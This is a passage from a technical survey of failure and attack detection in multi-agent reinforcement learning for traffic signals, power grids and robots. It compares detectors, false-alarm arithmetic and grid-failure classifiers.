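The collision counts from Gross and colleagues suggest how often a reward can miss collisions. About 1,250 of the 25,000 runs counted as failures. For the shared-network agents, applying the collision rates for failing and normal runs gives roughly 280 failing runs with a collision and 3,780 normal ones, so about 93 per cent of the runs with a collision counted as normal. For separately trained agents, the share is about 90 per cent.

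Collisions seem not to have counted in the Simple Spread runs of the paper's main comparison, although the paper says its environments penalise them. In Simple Spread, the collision penalty is separate from the shared part of the reward, and the average rewards in those runs, −56.6 and −34.5, almost exactly match the averages the paper reports for the shared part alone. If collisions did not count, the agents had no direct reason to avoid them.

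Power grids have a similar conflict between goals. Delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current and wastes less energy, so agents rewarded only for low losses could push the voltage past its upper limit. *Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control* (2024) uses ten agents to minimise losses on a simulated network with 118 connection points, and treats the voltage limits as a separate requirement. Reporting violations separately from the reward, as this paper does, would also help in live operation.

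### A compromised agent

An attacker can control an agent's actions directly or feed it false observations. Kazari and colleagues treat the two cases alike because teammates observe only the agent's actions. A compromised agent can look much like a faulty one to its teammates, but an attacker can choose the agent and the moment that will hurt the team most.

Lee and colleagues measured how much this matters in their StarCraft experiments. These are the average win rates of the standard team:

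| Disturbance | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Random | 78.6% |
| Targeted, one agent at a time | 69.6% |
| Targeted, several agents together | 39.4% |

On average, random disturbance caused about two thirds as much loss as targeting single agents, though it did slightly more damage in two of the six scenarios. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from losing a teammate's cooperation, whether or not that loss was deliberate. Results also varied widely between scenarios. With several agents targeted, the win rate was 84.4 per cent in one scenario and 10.4 per cent in another.

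Kazari and colleagues cite 2022 work by Guo and others in which attacks on one agent caused up to 100 per cent performance loss. This worst case, like the StarCraft figures, comes from simulation.

### How one agent's deviation spreads

Each agent learns to respond to what its teammates do, so one agent's error changes what the others observe and then how they act. This spread, called a cascade, can make the error bigger. Suppose signal B releases a line of cars five seconds early. The first cars stop at signal C's red light, and the last ones may miss the next green and wait another full cycle, a delay of a minute or more.

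This can mislead a detector that scores each agent by how far it deviates from normal. In the following example, a source agent's deviation grows by 0.1 at each step, and its neighbour amplifies that deviation threefold. Both agents have an alarm threshold of 0.25.

| Step | Source agent | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 (alarm) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 (alarm) | 0.9 |

The detector flags the neighbour after one step, while the source is still well below its threshold. This is a downstream-first alarm. The source triggers its own alarm two steps later, but would never have done so if it had returned to normal after the second step. An operator who followed the first alarm would switch off or repair the wrong agent.

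Delay has the opposite effect. If the deviation takes three steps to reach the neighbour, the neighbour's alarm sounds at step 4, after the source's. Downstream-first alarms are therefore more likely where agents affect each other quickly and strongly. The operator could also give the sensitive neighbour a higher threshold. At 0.75, both alarms would sound at step 3, but the detector would take longer to detect a fault that began at the neighbour.

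In a Simple Spread example with five agents, Shefin and colleagues disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first alarm came at step 7, on agent 1. Agent 3's score rose comparatively little during the attack.

Such cases were a minority in their experiments. The first alarm failed to identify the disturbed agent in 0.9 to 16 per cent of runs, depending on the game and training algorithm, though some of these may be runs without any alarm. The researchers created every disturbance in the same general way, so the range may not hold for a slowly drifting sensor. The first alarm's failure to identify the disturbed agent motivates their method for tracing a cascade back to its source.

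Repairing the source of a failure may not end it either, because a road can stay jammed after the faulty signal works again. Li and colleagues therefore measure resilience separately from robustness. They start a run in a disturbed state, remove the disturbance and add up the reward from then on. Some teams recovered well but could not work under a lasting disturbance, and others did the reverse. In both cases, the researchers found situations that looked alike to an agent but needed slightly different responses.

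### Why the team reward hides the failing agent

The simplest way to detect failure in a team is to monitor its total reward. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) uses a typical setup of nine traffic signals in a square grid, where the team reward is the sum of nine local rewards. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose nine local rewards vary independently, each with a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 6. The team reward then has a mean of −180 and a standard deviation of 6 × √9 = 18. If a fault in one signal lowers its local reward to −40, that reward is 3.3 standard deviations below its mean. The team reward falls to −200, which is only 1.1 standard deviations below its mean, so an alarm set at two standard deviations would not go off.

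Teammates can further mask the fault by compensating for it. If the neighbours send less traffic towards the faulty signal and recover 8 points between them, the team reward is −192, which is 0.7 standard deviations below average. Faults are harder to detect in larger teams. With 100 signals, the team's standard deviation is 60, and one signal would have to lose 120 points to set off the same alarm. Real junctions also get busy at the same hours, which widens the normal range of the total and makes single faults even harder to detect.

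When working agents compensate for failed ones, road users benefit, but the team has less spare capacity for the next failure. In the microgrid that lost little performance when some of its agents failed, an operator who watched only the overall result might not notice the failures.

Logging the nine local rewards separately would reveal the fault in the traffic example, but it would not always locate the cause, because B's mistake can cause a queue at C. In games where the agents receive only one shared score, there may be no local rewards to log.

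Shefin and colleagues disturbed the same agent equally strongly at two moments in a run, one when their method predicted a large effect on a teammate and one when it predicted a small effect. The teammate's policy stayed unstable for longer after the disturbance with the larger predicted effect in 54.5 to 82.4 per cent of comparisons. When they measured the effect by the drop in team reward instead, the prediction held in only 47.7 to 62.3 per cent, where chance is 50. This fits the idea that reward masks trouble in individual agents, but it may also mean that many of the unstable periods did the team no harm.

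### What has happened outside simulation

Some of these failures have occurred on real roads. The clearest cases come from the two Interstate 24 projects:

| Cause | Case on a real road |
|---|---|
| Sensor error | Roadside radar missed some of the slow traffic that cameras recorded, so the speed limit policy missed it too |
| Lost link | The server that sent target speeds to 100 test cars went offline for about ten minutes |
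| Conditions outside training | The speed limit policy often needed correction at signs with a lower legal maximum, which its training had not allowed for |

The lost link affected cars with single-agent training, so only the other two cases involve a MARL policy.

The evidence above for coordination failures, actuator faults, compromised agents and cascades comes from simulation. Field cases may well exist, but a cascade would be hard to recognise afterwards without detailed logs from every agent.

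Research on detection has concentrated on one of these causes. Kazari and colleagues assume a single compromised agent, although they say their method would also work with several. Shefin and colleagues disturb one chosen agent and assume each failure has one source. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, test undisturbed teams, and they note that earlier testing of cooperative teams mostly studied deliberate disturbances. Real faults often have a common cause. For example, a storm that cuts the power to three junctions creates three sources of failure at once.

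## Detectors built for one agent, and why they do not carry over to a team

Researchers could detect some problems in a single learned agent before they had detectors for learned teams. Most of these methods look for situations unlike those in training, called out-of-distribution situations. Some newer ones, built for robots, learn from examples of past failures instead. An operator could attach either kind to every traffic signal, robot or battery, so the case for team detectors depends on how poorly that would work.

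### Density of the agent's internal features

Just before it picks an action, a policy network turns its observation into a list of numbers called features. In familiar situations the features should fall in a familiar region. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a detector in four steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its features together with the action it picks.
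2. For each action, compute the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. For a new observation with features f, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance (f − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(f − μ) to each action's mean, and keep the smallest.
4. Raise an alarm if this distance exceeds a threshold.

With a single feature, the distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between the feature's value and its mean. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the mean, so the distance is 3² = 9.

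If the features for each action follow a bell curve, the squared distance to the right mean follows a chi-squared distribution, which is used to set the threshold. With 50 features, only 5 per cent of normal observations score above 67.5. Using the smallest distance to any action's mean can only lower that rate. If the features do not follow a bell curve, the 5 per cent limit is not guaranteed.

The researchers tested the detector on six Atari games. Half the images in each test set were abnormal, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They also tested a robust version, which computes the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the data. When a policy trained on Breakout received images from Asterix, the standard version was right 50.4 per cent of the time and the robust version 90.6 per cent. But when an Asterix policy received images from Space Invaders,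 the robust version was right only 46.4 per cent of the time.

In a third game, Enduro, the robust version scored 95.9 per cent in five of six tests, probably because it caught every abnormal image in those five but also flagged 8.2 per cent of the normal ones, more than the 5 per cent the theory allows.

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses a distance of this kind to switch between a learned controller and a fallback control method.

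### Entropy of the policy

Many policies give each action a probability. The entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. A traffic signal that gives its four phases probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17, and one that gives each phase 0.25 has the maximum, 1.39.

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, use the entropy of a policy's action probabilities as an alarm score, on the theory that training lowers this entropy in the situations it covers. The method needs no extra model or data, but it offers no guarantee and does not work for agents without action probabilities, such as those trained by Q-learning.

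They trained 40 policies, each on four levels of CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum score. They then tested whether entropy could distinguish new levels from the training levels. Entropy's median AUC was 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 of an autoencoder, a network that flags images it cannot reconstruct well. For individual policies, entropy's AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76.

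Entropy did better, with a median AUC of 0.74, when the researchers computed it from a copy of the policy saved after its first training update. This counts against the theory behind the method, because a policy can hardly have become decisive after one update. An operator could keep the early copy as a separate monitor, but its entropy would not measure how sure the working policy is.

### Prediction error of a learned model

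A detector can also learn how the environment normally responds to the agent. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) describes the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) as the state of the art at the time. PEDM trains several networks on normal runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. During deployment, each network draws several candidate next states, and the score is the squared error of the closest candidate. If the candidate queue lengths after a green light are 5, 6 and 7 cars and the sensor reports 12, the score is (12 − 7)² = 25.

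Nasvytis and colleagues argue that such detectors miss errors that persist over time. For example, a sensor that always reads three cars too many still reports the right change from one step to the next. Earlier tests mostly used noise independent at each step, or a fixed change such as different gravity. Their alternative, DEXTER, computes many statistics of recent readings, such as peaks and correlations over time, and scores how unusual they are. A variant adds up evidence over many steps before it raises an alarm.

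Simple statistics may be enough for detection. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use only the mean over an episode and a measure of the episode's similarity to the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong alternatives, with about 600 times less computation.

The broadest comparison so far is by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They ran fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, from a lunar lander to a walking humanoid, with ten separately trained policies in each. The faults were random sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. Five of the results:

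| Detector | AUC | False-alarm rate when it catches 95% of abnormal steps | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI (the researchers' own) | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 steps |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 13 steps |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46 steps |
| Disagreement among prediction networks | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 steps |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 steps |

The Mahalanobis detector in this test used the raw state, so the result does not apply directly to a detector that uses a policy's features. ACTI compares two learned models, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the previous state. The comparison did not help, and the researchers recommend using only the forward model. Most of the gain came from averaging the score over 20 steps, though adjusting for how the score normally changes during a run also helped.

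That adjustment matters because detector scores often drift during a run even when nothing is wrong. When the researchers marked the later part of normal runs as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect a fault. They therefore compared each faulty run with a normal run at the same time step. They had developed this procedure in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark with eight detectors and nine types of anomaly, where it cut one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.54. Older published figures that lack such a control may be too high.

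### Failure detectors for robot policies

An unfamiliar situation is not always a failure, and this matters most for general-purpose robots. A vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, often has to do tasks it was not trained on, so a detector that flags every new task would be useless.

*SAFE* (2025) trains on both successful and failed runs. At each time step, a small network takes the features from the policy's last layers and returns a failure score. People need to label only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

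The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses a set of successful runs to work out how high the score normally gets at each point in a task. An operator picks a rate α, say 10 per cent, and the method sets the threshold so that a new successful run has at most that probability of ever crossing it. The bound holds even if the scores do not follow a bell curve, but the new run must come from the same conditions as the earlier ones. The bound does not limit how many failures the detector will miss.

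In simulation, one version of SAFE had an average AUC of 0.81 on tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on new tasks. The AUC of a Mahalanobis detector using the same policies' features fell from 0.80 to 0.67, which fits the argument that novelty and failure are different. The threshold in these tests came from familiar tasks, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the new ones.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested what happens when conditions change, using a real robot arm with clutter, new objects and different lighting. They added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data for training the detector and setting its threshold. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right:

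| Method | F1, policy π₀ | F1, policy π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Predicting failure every time | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE for both policies, but for π₀, always predicting failure gave a higher F1 than either detector. The detectors' F1 scores are averages over a wide range of thresholds, including poor ones, so a well-chosen threshold might do better.

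Other recent work tries to give earlier or more precise warnings. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action and estimates the risk before the robot carries it out. *FailureSpot* (2026) aims to identify the time steps at which a run is failing, also using a conformal threshold.

### What goes wrong when each agent checks itself

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a self-check is not enough because an attacker may control the agent's actions. Suppose an attacker holds signal B on green. B's sensors report ordinary queues at first, so its features and entropy look normal. A detector based on either flags nothing until the resulting jam becomes unusual.

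The argument is weaker against detectors that use prediction error. In the tests by Mittag and colleagues, the stuck actuator ignored some commands, but the detector received only the commanded action, so the next state could contradict the prediction. If a traffic signal commanded red but recorded cars still leaving, the detector's score would also rise. An attacker can avoid this by changing the recorded command to green, so that it matches the cars' movement. A self-check can therefore detect a broken actuator, but a teammate or a central system is better placed to detect an attacker who controls the whole agent.

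### What goes wrong with a central monitor

The same paper objects that a central monitor must collect every agent's private observations and would detect an attack without identifying which agent was attacked.

The data objection is serious for drones with poor radio links, but less so for the speed limit system on Interstate 24, which already collects every observation and action in one place.

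A monitor that gives one score for the whole team cannot show which junction is affected. A central monitor could instead predict the next queue length at each junction and report where the prediction was wrong. This would show where the problem appeared, but it may have started elsewhere.

A joint model also needs far more normal data than separate models do. With eight readings from one junction, a covariance matrix has 36 distinct entries to estimate. For ten junctions, separate matrices have 360 entries in total, while a joint matrix has 3,240. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' method also needs a mean and a covariance matrix for each action, so applying it to the joint actions of ten four-phase signals would require more than a million of each.

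### Teammates as part of the input

Shefin and colleagues point out that each agent's observations partly reflect what its teammates do. A change in agent B's behavior can therefore set off agent C's novelty detector even though C is working properly.

Prediction also gets harder, because C's next queue depends on B's action. C may not observe that action, so its model has to average over everything B might do. This may matter little when B is predictable. For a single agent, Mittag and colleagues found that leaving the agent's own action out of the model lowered the AUC by only 0.01, probably because their policies almost always took the same action in the same state. One cannot infer from this how much leaving out a teammate's action would lower the AUC, especially when the two agents observe different parts of the road.

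The same dependence can help detection, because a problem at B also leaves traces in C's data. Shefin and colleagues use this by running a separate curvature test on each agent, similar to one that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen developed for single agents.

Their results are also the best evidence on whether a single-agent method still works when feedback between agents mixes causes and effects. The first alarm from their separate tests identified the right agent in at least 84 per cent of runs, before any analysis of how the agents affect each other. A single-agent test therefore carried over quite well in those games, although they argue that feedback makes it hard to tell one agent's failure from a failure of the whole system. Such a test could do much worse where agents affect each other more strongly, or where several faults start at once.

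### Ninety monitors and rare failures

Teammates can check each other in case self-checks miss a compromised agent. In the 2023 design by Kazari and colleagues, every agent keeps a separate predictor for each teammate, so ten agents need 10 × 9 = 90 predictors.

Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal episodes, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 90 does so in a given normal episode is 0.99⁹⁰ = 0.405, so at least one raises a false alarm in 59.5 per cent of normal episodes. Reducing the team's rate to 1 per cent would require each monitor to raise a false alarm in only about one normal episode in 9,000.

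The monitors would not really be independent, because an unusual but harmless action by one agent could trigger all nine monitors that watch it. If those nine always raised false alarms together, but independently of the monitors watching other agents, the team's false-alarm rate would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. The lowest possible rate is 1 per cent, if all 90 monitors always raised false alarms together, and the highest is 90 per cent, if no two ever raised one in the same episode.

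Operators have two simple ways to reduce the number of false alarms:

- Each agent could watch only its neighbours. Ten signals along one road would need 18 monitors, and the rate would be 16.5 per cent if they were independent.
- The system could wait until two agents flag the same teammate. With 90 independent monitors, this lowers the rate from 59.5 to about 3.4 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if the monitors tended to make the same mistakes, and the system would miss trouble that only one teammate can observe.

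Combining different detectors for one agent raises the same issue. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with one detector for erratic movements and another for a robot that steadily does the wrong thing. According to the paper, raising an alarm when either detector fires may, in the worst case, increase the risk of false alarms.

How often failures occur matters as much as the number of monitors. If one episode in 1,000 fails, a detector that catches 99 per cent of failures and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise 1,098 alarms over 100,000 episodes. Only 99 of them, about 9 per cent, would be correct, or about ten false alarms for every real one. At the 59.5 per cent false-alarm rate of the 90 monitors, there would be about 600 false alarms for every real one.

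The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be correct. Setting a conformal threshold at that level takes at least 999 successful runs, all under the conditions the detector will face in use. Current detectors raise far more false alarms than this. Mittag and colleagues set their thresholds so that about 5 per cent of normal time steps triggered an alarm, or about 50 steps in a normal run of 1,000.

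The same detector would be useful on a robot that fails often. *SAFE* cites success rates of 30 to 60 per cent for vision-language-action policies on new tasks. If half of all runs fail, 99 per cent of the detector's alarms are right. Good results on such robots are therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a road or power grid where failures are rare.

### Is detection for teams "underdeveloped"?

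Shefin and colleagues describe methods for interpretable failure detection and attribution in MARL as "underdeveloped". A comparison with single-agent work mostly supports them:

| | One agent | Team of learned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Fifteen detectors in one comparison, including four from the researchers who ran it | A few, designed for different kinds of failure |
| Shared tests | *OOD-RL-Bench* and several earlier benchmarks | The same games, but each group creates or defines its own failures |
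| Physical tests | Robot arms | Simulation only, in the work of Kazari, Shefin, Gross and their colleagues |
| Guarantees | Limits on false alarms, under assumptions | A limit on the harm from certain hard-to-detect attacks, under assumptions |

The team methods cannot be compared directly because they lack the shared tests available for single-agent detectors. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built a single-agent benchmark for changes in how the environment responds because none was established. Later researchers could run their detectors on the same tasks, so Nasvytis and colleagues could report that PEDM tied with Danesh and Fern's method on that benchmark.

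Single-agent work also offers more guarantees. SAFE limits false alarms, and *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) combines a learned model of normal transitions with conformal prediction. For teams, Kazari and colleagues instead limit how much damage an attacker can do while keeping the average normality score above the alarm threshold. Neither kind of guarantee limits how often a detector will miss an ordinary fault.

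Single-agent research has a smaller lead over team research in physical tests than it appears to, because its tests on real robot arms involve policies trained mainly on recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The fifteen-detector comparison used only simulation, as did the team experiments. Single-agent research also has no lead in identifying which agent failed, because a single-agent detector never has to do this.

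Much of single-agent detection is underdeveloped, as is detection for learned teams. Nasvytis and colleagues trace the first practical detector for reinforcement learning to work by Sedlmeier and others in 2020, only three years before Kazari and colleagues' first team detector. Delayed observations are still hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.68 for ACTI in two environments.

### The older methods of control engineering

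Fault detection for teams is arguably not new. Kazari and colleagues cite 2011 work by Shames and others on decentralised fault detection, and 2019 work by Ye and others on fault-tolerant control.

These methods use equations to calculate what a working system should do, then compare the result with measurements. Suppose an inverter should raise a voltage from 0.94 to 1.00 times its nominal level, but the meter still reads 0.94. The difference of 0.06, called the residual, is far larger than normal measurement error, so the inverter or the meter is probably faulty. Because the prediction comes from physics, an engineer can check it, and the monitor doesn't need a large collection of normal runs.

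Kazari and colleagues argue that this approach needs a known model of the environment and the agents' policies. In MARL, they say, the environment is unknown and the policies are neural networks, so model-based detection is infeasible.

The reply is convincing for a road full of human drivers but weaker for a high-voltage grid, whose operator normally has a good model of the network. PEDM and similar detectors offer a compromise by calculating much the same residual from a learned model, but they lose the link to physics.

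An agent may not know a teammate's policy or observations, but the operator has a copy of every trained network. If the logs contain each agent's observations, the operator can run them through the network again and compare the result with the action the agent took. For a policy that always picks its most probable action, any mismatch means that something changed the action after the policy chose it. This check takes little computation and needs no model of the road. It would not detect false sensor readings or a coordination failure, because in both cases every agent does what its policy prescribes.

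## Predicting failure from measurements of the grid, the road or the robot

An operator can also monitor the physical system instead of the agents' policies. An overloaded power line is at risk of failing whether the cause is a false reading, a clash between agents or a storm. The monitor can be an ordinary classifier. Engineers collect measurements from many runs, label each one by whether a failure soon followed, and train a model to predict the label. They then check which measurements the model relied on most. This method needs no access to the agents' networks, so it works with any controller, but it needs many recorded failures, which usually come from a simulator.

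### Forty thousand failures on a simulated grid

*Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) studies failures in a simulated grid with 118 substations. The grid comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions organised by the French grid operator RTE. Each scenario covers one week in 2,016 five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnects lines without warning. A line that stays over its limit for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, which pushes its current onto other lines. The run fails when the grid can no longer meet demand.

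The study compared three controllers and ran each alone, so none of its failures come from a team of controllers. The first never acts. The second, Senior, rearranges the connections at a substation when the most heavily loaded line reaches 95 per cent of its limit. The third, TopoAgent, extends Senior by looking for a better overall arrangement once the load passes 85 per cent. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) cites two papers on multi-agent controllers for the same task.

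Each controller ran ten times on each of 1,662 scenarios, with different random events each time. The do-nothing controller failed in 99 per cent of its runs, Senior in 70 per cent and TopoAgent in 69 per cent. The runs produced 39,635 failures in total, slightly fewer than the "over 40k" in the paper's introduction.

To sort the failures into types, the researchers took the state of the grid one step before each failure. They reduced its 4,295 measurements to 13 summary numbers, such as the count of disconnected lines, and then to six combinations of these. An algorithm called k-means placed five centres among the failures, assigned each failure to its nearest centre, moved each centre to the average of its group, and repeated this until the groups settled. The researchers named each group after the number that stood out most:

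| Failure type | Do-nothing | Senior | TopoAgent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 10% | 61% | 58% | 39% |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% | 30% |
| Lower consumption | 26% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Higher flow on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Higher generator output | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The two active controllers reconnect lines automatically, which probably explains why they had far fewer failures with many lines out. Most of their failures came after they had rearranged several substations. The rearranging may not have caused these failures, because a controller that keeps the grid running longer has more time to make changes. The changed-topology group had the longest median survival, at about 41 hours. It also includes 1,573 failures of the do-nothing controller, which never rearranges anything. The group names therefore describe the grid's state just before it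 failed, and an operator should not read them as causes.

The choice of baseline also affects the groups. In the smallest group, average generator output had risen to more than 100 times its starting level. All scenarios start at night, when some generators produce almost nothing, so a normal morning rise in output can look enormous.

### What 87 per cent accuracy means

The researchers took measurements five, three and one steps (25, 15 and 5 minutes) before each failure. For comparison, they added an equal number of heavily loaded moments after which the grid survived for more than six steps. Using only heavily loaded moments made the test harder and more useful, because a quiet night is easy to distinguish from a grid about to fail.

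The best of five models, LightGBM, builds a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It chose the right class out of four (survival, or failure in 25, 15 or 5 minutes) 82 per cent of the time, and correctly distinguished survival from failure 87 per cent of the time. The abstract gives 86 and 91 per cent, but the results table and the discussion give the lower figures. The model also distinguished survival from failure with 87 per cent accuracy on 6,036 observations from a separate set of scenarios, which suggests that it had not simply memorised particular runs.

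Accuracy depends on how common each class is. Half the observations in this study were survivals, so a model that always predicted survival would score 50 per cent. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of correct answers in each class. Always predicting survival would score 25 per cent on this measure, and LightGBM scored 76 per cent.

These figures give a rough estimate of the two error rates an operator needs. If the test data had the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, the model recognised about 94 per cent of survivals and raised some kind of alarm for about 80 per cent of failures.

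Failures are far rarer on real grids than in this test data. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 heavily loaded moments come shortly before a failure. At the same error rates, the model would catch 80 of them and raise 594 false alarms, so about one alarm in eight would be correct. Its accuracy would be 93.9 per cent, lower than the 99 per cent a model would get by never raising an alarm.

The warnings were also weakest furthest ahead of a failure, when they would have been most useful. Five minutes before a failure, the model gave the correct class an average probability of 81 per cent. At 25 minutes, it gave survival an average probability of 38 per cent. Lehna and colleagues explain that a sudden attack on a line can destabilise the grid very quickly. Before the opponent attacks, the measurements may contain no sign of the coming failure.

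### The lines and regions that mattered

Each split in a decision tree is a yes-or-no test of one measurement, such as whether line 175 has been overloaded for more than two steps. The study measures feature importance by gain, which is how much a measurement's splits improve the predictions. Of the 30 most important measurements, 16 were how long a particular line had been over its limit. The highest-ranked generator measurement was 10th, and the highest-ranked load measurement was 27th.

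Lehna and colleagues then averaged the scores for each line, generator and load and marked the top ones on a map of the grid. Three regions stood out:

- One region gets power through the line between substations 21 and 22, which the opponent often disconnects. The only local generator is at substation 18, and the lines from there overload within three steps.
- Another contains the connection between substations 68 and 76, one of the few routes between two parts of the grid. A generator next to it often produces up to five times its starting output.
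- The last contains five of the 23 lines that the opponent can attack. Losing them forces more power through the remaining lines.

Feature importance works well for finding weak points in the grid itself, such as the line between substations 21 and 22. This line was lost in 4,057 failures, about a tenth of the total, and the count was nearly the same for every controller: 1,367 for do-nothing, 1,312 for Senior and 1,378 for TopoAgent. According to the paper, no available action could save the grid once the opponent had cut this line. The researchers call this a design error in the simulated grid and suggest allowing controllers to cut off some consumers in an emergency. Retraining an agent would not fix the problem, but a manager with this map would know to strengthen the grid there.

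The top 30 measurements include some that are less useful, such as the number of steps since the scenario began, because a real grid has no such starting point. The ranking also covers all the training data together, so it does not explain why a particular alarm went off. If two measurements carry the same information, the trees may use one and leave the other with a low score.

### Why the ranking does not identify the agent at fault

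Suppose an agent at substation P makes a switching change that sends more current through a line, and an agent at substation Q could relieve the line but does not. The overload on the line will be the strongest predictor of failure. It would be just as strong a predictor if the agent at P had acted sensibly and a storm had caused the extra current, because the measurements of the line would be the same. Feature importance can therefore show where the stress is, but not whose decision caused it.

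The risk that a measurement indicates also depends on the controller. In Lehna and colleagues' model, the type of controller was the 17th most important feature, probably because a competent controller can fix an overload that would make the grid fail if left alone.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. They gave two controllers a simple rule for raising an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, so that an operator would have time to respond. By this standard, Lehna and colleagues' five-minute class gives too little warning.

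The rule gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for a controller that did nothing, but in only 10 for one that searched for corrective actions. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack, raised the counts to 21 and 13. The active controller often solved the problem that had set off the alarm, and it failed for more complicated reasons that the rule did not capture. False alarms also used up a limited budget that represented the operator's attention. An operator who replaces or retrains a controller should therefore expect to retrain the failure monitor too.

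In the competition the paper reports, entrants had to operate the grid and warn of their own failures, naming one of three regions. The best entry completed 16 of 24 weekly scenarios and gave a valid alarm in five of the eight it failed. The runner-up also failed eight and gave a valid alarm in four. An alarm that named the wrong region lost a third of the points, and the published scores suggest that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region, compared with about three expected from random guessing. Both entries relied largely on overloads to decide when to raise an alarm, which may explain why they were better at timing their alarms than at naming the region.

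Later work on grids includes the controller's action in the prediction. In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) replayed 2,860 stressed moments on a small simulated grid with 14 substations. They replayed each moment with eight different actions, keeping everything else the same, and trained a model to predict the next five steps. When two ways of shifting output between generators led to different results, the model ranked them correctly 80.6 per cent of the time. Without the action as an input, its accuracy necessarily fell to 50 per cent, because it received the same input for both options. Measurements of the grid alone therefore cannot show which action is better.

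The model also worked as a controller. In 90 test runs, it reduced the failure rate from 53.3 per cent with no action to 12.2 per cent, close to the 11.1 per cent of a planner that could simulate the true outcomes. It was better at ranking actions than at predicting their effects. In one case, it correctly chose to reconnect a line, but an operator who saw only its prediction would have expected the overload to continue. It predicted that the worst-loaded line would still carry 173 per cent of its limit, but the true figure was 87 per cent.

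Liu and Tian used the replays to choose actions, but an investigator could use the same method on a past failure by removing one agent's switch and rerunning the simulation. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) also ranks possible actions by the overload risk predicted after each one.

### Checking sensors and queues at traffic signals

A road operator has to define when failure occurs, for example when a queue reaches back to the previous junction, because roads have no equivalent of a blackout. A classifier could then learn to predict this failure from traffic counts, just as a classifier on a grid learns to predict blackouts from grid measurements.

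A simpler check may be enough to detect faulty sensors. The number of cars between two junctions can change only by the number that enter minus the number that leave. Suppose 20 cars are on the road between signals A and B. In the next minute, a sensor at A counts 15 cars entering and one at B counts 5 leaving, so there should now be 30 cars. If the queue sensor reports none, at least one sensor is wrong. B's policy cannot make this comparison if it receives only the queue reading.

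The check alone does not identify the faulty sensor, but data from a neighbouring signal can help. If signal C counts 15 cars arriving from B while B's counter records only 5 leaving, B's counter is probably faulty. Small errors also add up. A sensor that misses 2 per cent of 600 cars an hour is 12 cars out after one hour, so the system has to reset its count regularly, for example when a camera shows that the road is empty.

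This check would detect an attacker who changes one reading, but not one who changes all of them consistently. A separate source of data gives better protection. On Interstate 24, cameras revealed slow traffic that the radar had missed.

An operator can find abnormal queues by comparing each queue's length with its length at the same hour in earlier weeks. This method can detect a coordination failure that a sensor check would miss, because it works even when every sensor and policy is working correctly. It would also flag the traffic leaving a stadium, or signal C if bad timing at signal B had filled the road to C.

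### Robots that compare each other's motion

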